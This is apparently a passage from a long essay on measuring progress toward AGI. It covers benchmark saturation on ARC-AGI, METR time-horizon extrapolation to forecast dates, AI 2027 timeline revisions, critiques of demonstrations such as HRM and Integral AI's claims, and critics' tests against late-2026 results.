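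*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends several tasks in different formats for each faculty, partly for this reason. It also notes that tools can change what a task measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, for example, the quiz no longer tests its memory. The paper still favours testing a whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model alone. This seems right for judging what a system can do, though it makes it harder to tell which part produced the result.

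The framework was a plan for tests, most of which didn't exist yet. DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April 2026, and the results were due on 1 June.

In November Oran Kelly, who co-wrote the framework, announced a reliability test with 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), it checks whether models can answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, not just once.

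Such a test can reveal a weakness that an average score conceals. If a model gets each easy question right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of answering one such question correctly ten times in a row, but only about a 0.4% chance of getting through 544 questions without a mistake.

### When developers aim at the test

A benchmark is saturated when scores are too near the top to separate one system from another. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. With the adapter, they all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the test could hardly distinguish the highest level of reasoning effort from no reasoning.

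Saturation can mean that systems have mastered the ability being tested or that developers have learned how to pass the test. The second can happen without cheating, because public puzzles get into training data and a team that knows the format can generate thousands of similar puzzles for practice. *ARC Prize 2025* discusses a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3. ARC-AGI gives models numbers in place of colours, and Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for.

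Frieder (2026) shows in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* how much work can go into one benchmark. His system runs an open language model offline and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. He compressed the model, changed how it stores its history, trained it on records of earlier attempts and had it keep files of confirmed rules. He credits the scores to the combination of many such choices. He did not train the system on the test games, so it had to work those out itself. But a team could spend a year raising its score this way and end up with a system that is only slightly better at anything else.

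The usual defence is to hold out some tasks so that developers never see them. In July 2026 Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system that scored 100% on them for $2,986. The best verified score on the held-out games at that time was 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap came from better harnesses and part may have come from familiarity with the public games, but we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed. Two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on held-out games, which suggests that the public scores were an early sign of real ability.

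Held-out tasks protect against memorised answers but not against practice on the same type of problem. Designers can respond to such practice by releasing new versions. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. A new version makes the differences between systems visible again, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The winning contest score fell from 55.5% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 because the puzzles became harder, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how far systems are from AGI.

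Critics may object that new versions of ARC-AGI unfairly change the standard. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. That is a fair answer, but it also means that no ARC-AGI score so far could have shown that a system was AGI. The tests are better at showing that a system isn't AGI, because one that can't learn a simple game most people can learn lacks something that general intelligence requires, even if it does well in mathematics.

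Human baselines give scores a fixed point of comparison if readers know which people the baselines represent. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. But the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which excludes people who gave up. "Humans can solve 100%" means that people can solve every game, though an individual player might do much worse. A system that matches the baseline on every level could therefore perform much better than a typical person.

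None of these defences can show that a test predicts what a system will do outside it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says researchers still need evidence on how each faculty relates to performance in real work. They could collect it by testing a dozen systems, giving them several months of ordinary office work, and checking whether the systems with the best profiles did the best work. If a rise from the 30th to the 60th percentile in planning made no difference to whether projects got finished, the test would have poor construct validity, even if its designers had kept the questions secret.

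## From a measured trend to a date

METR's time horizon is easier to relate to real work than most test scores because it is measured in a skilled person's working time. It has also grown at a fairly steady rate since 2019, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a chosen length. That arithmetic is simple, but measuring the current horizon and deciding what length would amount to AGI are much harder.

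### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. The method has five steps:

1. Software engineers attempt each task, usually about four of them, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI system attempts the same task several times with the same instructions, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
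3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve passes 50% is the system's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizon against the system's release date.

METR posts the results on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, though it skips some models and takes a while to measure others.

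Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in step 3 as:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the system's chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more capable system, and a higher β means that its chances fall faster as tasks get longer. If t is in minutes, a system with α = 4 and β = 0.8 (illustrative values) would succeed at 98% of one-minute tasks, half of 32-minute tasks (its 50% horizon) and 18% of two-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time could only give it tasks of up to about ten minutes.

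The horizon does not measure how long the machine itself takes. A system with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but it probably solves some of them nearly every time and others almost never. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a system's attempts were independent, about 60% of its sets of attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, the figure is 83%. Running the system again therefore helps less than the 50% suggests.

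METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reported that the time a task takes people is a good predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. METR also said that the systems of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, and that it was unclear what the trend meant for the real world.

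### The date formula

If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, the wait for a longer horizon is:

months needed = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Going from one hour to eight hours takes three doublings, for example, which is 18 months if each takes six.

In February 2026 the best measured system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours, about one month of full-time work, would take a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was seven months, but results since 2024 suggested a tenfold increase every year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The wait would therefore be about 27 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one.

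However, the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows how far this uncertainty alone can move the date.

| Present horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 7 months each | Wait at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 35 months | 18 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 27 months | 14 months |
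| 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 months | 5 months |

If both sources of uncertainty are included, the month-long horizon could arrive between July 2026 and the beginning of 2029. Even this range assumes that the trend neither speeds up nor slows down.

The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6. In January 2026 METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But engineers had completed and timed only five of those 31, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the other times were mostly estimates. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, so the suite was close to saturated.

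Cotra, who works at METR, had made a forecast of this kind. In mid-January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half her 24-hour forecast within weeks. In March she guessed that the horizon, if anyone could still measure it, would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

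### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. Their full title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

The expanded suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was still roughly 3.6 months.

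GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the date formula predicts a horizon of about 46 hours by then at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one. A working week, about 40 hours, is closer to the faster rate's prediction. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was anywhere between 5.3 and 66 hours, the faster rate allows anything from 20 to 254 hours in September, and the slower one 11 to 132. Both ranges include 40 hours, so these two models can't show which rate is right, and the case for a 3.6-month doubling time has to come from the whole series of models.

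If the horizon was 40 hours in September and the faster rate continues, it will be around 80 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast would be much too low and her March guess somewhat too high. The horizon would reach 167 hours around April 2027, the same month a forecaster would have calculated in February 2026.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact, although it leaves out people who failed and sometimes comes from only a few attempts or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis on LessWrong, allowed for these uncertainties, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if every human time is too short by half, every horizon is too, and the proportional growth from one model to the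 next stays the same.

The horizons moved much more. If the human times were wrong by as much as times usually vary between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the faster rate. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would make a forecast date one or two months earlier.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR. Correcting for it would lengthen the time estimates for the harder tasks, so horizons would have been growing even faster than METR estimated.

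METR also tested work that requires judgement, and the models did worse on it. In one exercise, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

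How bad the first result is depends on how many human proposals the same staff would have found useful, since most first ideas for a new evaluation are probably poor. Still, designing evaluations is part of AI research, and a model that did it well would have helped METR build the harder evaluations it badly needs to measure such models.

The gap probably comes from how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer immediately, as it can by running tests on code or verifying a proof. A researcher who chooses a new direction may wait a year to find out whether it was a good choice, and may never be sure. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on a fourth, which tested a way of working that developers hadn't focused on in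 recent training, but it had too little earlier data to be confident.

The trend therefore supports forecasts about work with checkable results much better than forecasts about work in general. Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AGI is a milestone, told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's attempt to measure them.

### Is every doubling the same size?

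The date formula treats every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it. When Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, they found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

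Their version was better than METR's method at predicting results on tasks it hadn't been fitted to, by all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for systems of GPT-4's era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The estimates hardly changed for the strongest systems, so their work gives no reason to revise the 12 hours in the worked example. They also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

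Their analysis matters more for the future, because the longest tasks in the suite took about 30 hours. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way between 30 and 167 hours. If it rises as little over that range as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, AI systems could master the longer tasks in one or two releases, but if it rises steeply, they could take years.

Cotra gives a reason to think it might be flat. Debugging a failing test requires one person to keep the whole problem in mind, but a team can divide a month-long software project into parts. She compares very long projects to an arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which takes a child a long time but is no harder than one question. If this is right, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any length. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully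 work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But for software, a flat line seems at least as likely as a steep climb.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. A forecaster can therefore say that horizons are growing exponentially, but not that ability is. This is a good objection to loose talk about "exponential progress", but it matters less to someone who wants to know when AI will complete month-long software tasks, since the length of those tasks is measured in hours.

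METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR rates each one on 16 kinds of messiness. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8. METR itself says that, unlike real work, its tasks have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by METR's scale was 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's real work and 41 times the horizon on Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend, it would be 18 months behind at the faster rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and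 October than it would have on METR's trend.

Naam didn't have METR measurements for the models, so he converted their scores from another index, and some of the gap may come from the conversion. The conversion would have to be badly wrong to explain a 33-fold gap, though. Effects on ordinary jobs are likely to come substantially later than the formula predicts.

### One main source

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records. Costa concluded that the records couldn't support the forecast and audited them instead. The audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both a public estimate of their training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 models with downloadable weights had compute estimates but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate.

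This doesn't affect the date formula, which uses only release dates. But release dates don't explain why horizons grow. If companies could no longer buy so many chips, the trend might slow down. A forecaster estimating the slowdown would have seven systems to work with, all closed models.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 numerical results in the audit, or 73%, came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa chose the systems and doesn't present them as a complete list, so another selection would give a different percentage. But the 52 results share one set of tasks, so they aren't independent confirmations. If METR's tasks resemble the ones companies train on, all 52 horizons will be too long, and more results from the same tasks won't reveal the problem.

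A new version of the tasks can also change the apparent speed of progress. METR had measured seven systems on both the old suite and the January 2026 one. Costa calculates that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The old seven-month doubling time would therefore become about 5.8 months with no change in the AI systems. The new suite has more long tasks and may well be the better measure, so the shift could be a correction rather than an error. The change of suite explains only part of the difference between 7 months and 3.6.

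Costa thinks people should keep forecasting. They should name the version of the test, the exact set-up and the data that connect the trend to its supposed cause, and check the method against past results. Cotra's published percentiles came close to this standard, and readers could see within weeks that they were too low.

### From software tasks to AGI

The formula needs a target horizon, and nobody knows which horizon would amount to AGI. Choosing 167 hours because a month of work sounds long is arbitrary, since nothing in METR's data makes it a threshold. Assuming that progress to longer software tasks must lead to AGI would be an example of the first-step fallacy, unless something connects software to the rest of human work.

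The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to connect the measured trend to a date in three stages. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to its human research staff. The third is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which meets most definitions of AGI that leave out physical work.

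In the group's first model, the target for the automated coder was a time horizon at an 80% success rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR's new suite showed a faster trend. Some of the cut in doubling time may therefore reflect the change of tasks that Costa describes.

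The best 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so Kokotajlo's target was 10.4 doublings away. The next table shows how long those doublings would take if the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the same time or 10% more. The 10% is only an illustration.

| Each doubling takes | Wait from April 2026 | Date |
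|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | Mid-2028 |
| The same time | 42 months | Autumn 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | 68 months | Late 2031 |

Kokotajlo's actual forecast was mid-2028, so it depended on progress speeding up, as his model allows once AI starts automating AI research. A change of 10% per doubling would be very hard to detect in a few years of noisy measurements, but it would move the date by more than a year in one direction and two in the other.

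By August the group had become dissatisfied with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does. They preferred to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20:

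5 × log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives May 2028. The required uplift is easier to estimate than the required horizon, but the present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4, on average, and may have overestimated it. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a present uplift of 1.04 gives a date in 2030, and one of 4 gives September 2027.

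The group combined the uplift method with time horizons and a third method based on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which its members found somewhat encouraging. Their forecasts nevertheless changed a lot over the year:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
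| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates for the automated coder are medians, and Lifland was very uncertain about his. In August he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and another 10% that it would not arrive until after October 2070. Three months later he thought a more advanced system would probably exist within about a year.

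The group also kept checking its old scenario against actual progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by July new data had raised this to about 75%. In November the group calculated that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

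That calculation came from METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which showed a problem with the group's model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given an acceleration that large by November less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The later dates seem more reliable, because the February date depends on a small fraction of the simulations from a model that had just forecast the acceleration badly.

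Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The experts and superforecasters surveyed that spring had put a similar milestone around 2050. Lifland's team warns that it published quickly and may have made modelling errors, that it reached no firm conclusion about why its model had failed, and that the employees' reports behind some of the extrapolations may be too optimistic.

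The public evidence is also thinner than the number of methods suggests. The horizons, the low estimate of uplift and the November acceleration all come from METR, so a flaw in METR's work could affect several methods at once. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking METR's estimate of the acceleration. AI systems' current abilities strongly support the direction of the group's revisions, but a forecast that moves by two years in three months is not a good reason to believe in a particular year.

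All of this concerns the leading companies, but a small team could apply the same method to its own system, and a funder would learn much more from the results than from METR's plot. Suppose the system's horizon was 5 minutes one year and 20 minutes the next. The horizon would be doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach 167 hours in about four and a half years. The funder could check the following year whether it had reached 80 minutes. OpenCog published nothing comparable with its roadmap. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right that an unfinished AGI does badly at everything, its horizon would stay close to zero for most of the project, and there would be no growth from which to calculate a date.

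## Demonstrations and real results as evidence

A team whose scores are too low to form a trend can still give a demonstration, and Goertzel hoped that one he called an "AGI Sputnik" would win over funders. A demonstration is weaker evidence the more easily a team with the wrong approach could have staged it. An audience watching a robot make coffee on a stage can't tell whether the team trained it for six months in that one kitchen.

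### What makes a demonstration evidence

Some precautions make staging much harder:

- The team names its target in advance. If a team tries forty tasks, each with a 5% chance of working by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will work, and that is the one in the video.
- The builders haven't seen the tasks, so they can't have written special code or trained the system on the answers.
- Outsiders run the test and count the failures as well as the successes.
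- Someone removes parts of the system and repeats the test. If the system does just as well without the part that the team credits, the result isn't evidence for that part.
- One system does many different tasks without a redesign for each.

Not every claim needs all of these. To show that a machine can do a certain task, the team needs unseen tasks and an outside tester. To show that a particular design is the reason, the team also needs to remove parts of it and see whether the results change. A claim about general intelligence needs tests on a broad range of tasks. Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was otherwise a very good test, but it covered only chess.

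### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

In December 2025, Integral AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2021 by two former Google researchers, announced that it had successfully tested "the world's first AGI-capable model". The company had set three requirements: the system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar fields without existing datasets or human help, learn without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy to learn a skill than a person would.

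These requirements are more definite than the last stage of OpenCog's roadmap, and anyone could check the energy requirement with an electricity meter. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 100 hours of practice uses 2 kilowatt-hours, or about 10 if the rest of the body is included. A data-centre chip that draws 700 watts would use 2 kilowatt-hours in about three hours and 10 in about fourteen. The company needed only to report which skill its system had learned, how long the learning took and how much energy it used.

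The announcement contains no such numbers. Integral AI wrote that robots had acquired new skills in real environments without supervision, but it didn't say which skills, how many attempts failed or whether anyone outside the company was watching. It also wrote that it had chosen its requirements during the research, but readers can't check this because the requirements appear alongside the claim of success.

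The term "AGI-capable" is another problem. Jad Tarifi, the chief executive, described the model as "still in its infancy", so the company seems to be claiming that the design could develop into AGI. OpenCog's developers claimed much the same about CogPrime.

Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, found the claim credible after interviewing Tarifi. But a sincere, articulate founder would probably be just as impressive in an interview if his design were wrong. The model may still work, and Integral AI could change a sceptic's mind in a week by letting outsiders choose ten household skills and watch its robots learn them.

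### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore, gave outsiders far more to examine. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) described a network with only 27 million parameters and published its code. The design, called HRM, has two connected parts that run at different speeds. The fast part takes several steps on the details while the slow part holds the plan fixed, then the slow part updates once and the fast part starts again. The design was inspired by the brain, where different regions work on different timescales.

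HRM scored 40.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. It also solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the best routes through large mazes, on which the language models in the comparison scored zero. Wang and colleagues called the results a sign of HRM's potential as "a transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

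ARC Prize then ran the model on hidden puzzles and took it apart. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives these results, with the published score as 41%:

| What ARC Prize changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in place of public ones | 32% |
| The harder ARC-AGI-2 | 2% |
| An ordinary Transformer of the same size in place of the two-speed design | Within about 5 points of HRM |
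| One round of revising the draft answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Training on the 400 test puzzles' examples only, without 560 other puzzles | 31% |

The score mostly reflected real ability. A drop from 41% to 32% is at the high end of normal variation, and a model that had only memorised the public puzzles would have done much worse. A score of 32% is impressive for a network this small, trained and tested for $148.50.

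But the two-speed design contributed little. Most of the gain came from a loop around it, which the original paper hardly discusses. The model drafts an answer, then either stops or feeds the draft back in for another attempt. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The Transformer came close to HRM although nobody had tuned its settings, and HRM's extra computation may explain part of the remaining gap.

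The tests also undercut the claim about general-purpose reasoning. HRM trains on the worked examples of the very puzzles it will face, though never on their answers. Each puzzle has an identification code, and the model can't attempt one whose code was missing from its training. Someone who wants it to solve a new puzzle has to train it again. It needed only about a thousand puzzles, but Sapient made up to a thousand rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each, so the network may have practised on nearly a million. (ARC Prize found that 300 versions of each would have done almost as well.)

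Later work supports this diagnosis. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces HRM's two parts with one small network and has about a quarter of the parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), later analyses suggest that HRM's gains came largely from repetition, not from its hierarchy. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (October 2026) still listed the Tiny Recursive Model as the best of this family on ARC-AGI-2, at 7.8%, or about nine of 120 puzzles. That year's contest winner scored 91.25%.

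Sapient found something useful, but it wasn't the part it had named the model after, and the approach has made little progress on harder puzzles. A funder who had read only the original paper would have paid for the wrong idea. One outside group found this out with a few hundred dollars of computing and some researchers' time.

### Famous theorems

The most striking results of 2026 came from the largest companies. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, ran his own checks and confirmed both that proof and a 76,000-line version released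 on 25 November.

This is an excellent test of mathematical ability because the target had been public for 167 years, nobody had a solution for Claude to copy, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the checks.

This success was also one of several, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The next day, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

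It is less clear how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody has repeated the work with a less expert partner, so we don't know how well Claude would have done with one. Mathematicians working without Claude had been trying to find a proof since 1859.

The proofs also don't show how often the models fail. Suppose a model could solve only one famous problem in a hundred. A company that can check proofs automatically would discard the 99 failures and publish the one correct proof. A hospital can't use a system that way, because it has no automatic way to check a diagnosis as Lean checks a proof.

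Still, these results are better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's victory. The same Claude models that do mathematics also write software, answer questions about law and play ARC-AGI-3's games, and nobody had to rebuild them for each purpose. The theorems don't show whether the models are as good at work that nobody can check quickly.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gets closer to that kind of work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

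That is a rise from one project in forty to about two in five in thirteen months. Because people judge the results, the index is useful evidence against the objection that AI improves only where a computer can check the work. It would also be unreasonable to expect a score of 100%, since a second freelancer's work wouldn't always match the first's.

A system that fails most of the time can still save money. Suppose running the AI costs almost nothing and checking its work costs 10% of the project's price. A client who tries the AI first and hires a person when it fails would pay, on average, 10% of the price for checking and 58.7% for the person, saving about 31%. But the client has to be able to recognise bad work, and a company that wants to replace the person who does the checking needs an AI with a much higher score.

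The index consists of separate projects, each with a brief and something to deliver, so a high score doesn't show that an AI could hold a job for a year, learn how the office works and notice problems that nobody had mentioned.

The Remote Labor Index provides some perspective on claims that AGI is already here. In March 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, he believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios (2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), though he left it to users to decide whether the model qualified. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at about 21% on the index. By most of the definitions that mention work, a system that falls short on nearly four in five paid projects isn't AGI, even if it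 plays unfamiliar games well.

### What the critics asked for

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who defended Lenat's project, has been unusually willing to name tests. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and listed five things he thought AI still wouldn't be able to do:

1. Watch a film and explain who the characters are and what they want
2. Read a novel and answer questions about it reliably
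3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
5. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

He would concede if a system passed three of them. The Riemann proof suggests that the fifth has more or less been met, though "any proof" is a high standard. The fourth may be close, but few human programmers could promise 10,000 lines without a bug. The cooking test is the hardest to argue about and probably the furthest from being met.

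In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a technology changes the economy only as organisations adopt it, which tends to take decades. They therefore care more about whether people can depend on a model and how it affects real work than about what it can do once.

Other sceptics in 2025 asked for a machine that learns from a few examples and keeps learning after its release, as a new employee does. They also wanted to see AI make money for the businesses that use it, not just for the companies that sell it. Many of them cited the very low scores of leading models on ARC-AGI-2.

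| Demand | Evidence by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, unfamiliar puzzles | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes |
| Proofs a computer can check (Marcus) | The Riemann hypothesis in Lean | Mostly |
| Large bug-free programs (Marcus) | Models often finish software tasks that take people a day or more | Partly |
| A cook in any kitchen (Marcus) | No known pass | No |
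| Reliability | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | No |
| Learning on the job | Models keep notes and past reasoning, but lasting new skills are unproven | Partly |
| Learning from little data | Fewer actions than people need in new games, after training on vast amounts of text | Partly |
| Effects on productivity | Fast-growing revenue for AI companies, no large effect on GDP or employment | Not yet |

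Several of these verdicts are debatable, especially the one on learning from little data, since people also bring years of experience to a new game.

Learning on the job is the demand I would expect — if one asks what an employer would miss first — to matter most.

An assistant that rereads its notes every morning can seem to have learned the job, and for many purposes that is good enough. It stops being enough when the notes grow too long to reread, or when the job requires a skill that nobody can write down.

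Marcus's more recent criticism is broader and harder to test. Buntz describes an October 2025 talk, posted online in March 2026, in which Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and pointed to models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or drew five hands when someone asked for three. He also argued that the gains from more data and computing power had begun to shrink.

Events since then have counted against Marcus's view of the pace of progress, but less clearly against his view of its cause. Kaplan attributes most of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms, so Marcus may have been partly right that size alone wouldn't be enough. Marcus also favours hybrid systems with specialised parts, and a language model that writes proofs for a symbolic checker is loosely a hybrid. Testing Claude without the checker would show how much the checker contributed.

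In the same talk Marcus said that "maybe we don't need AGI right now", and praised AlphaFold 3, which only predicts protein structures. This is a view about what people should build, so it could be right even if AGI arrives next year. Kapoor's comment in November 2026, that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, is closer to a prediction that later results could refute.

### Moving the goalposts

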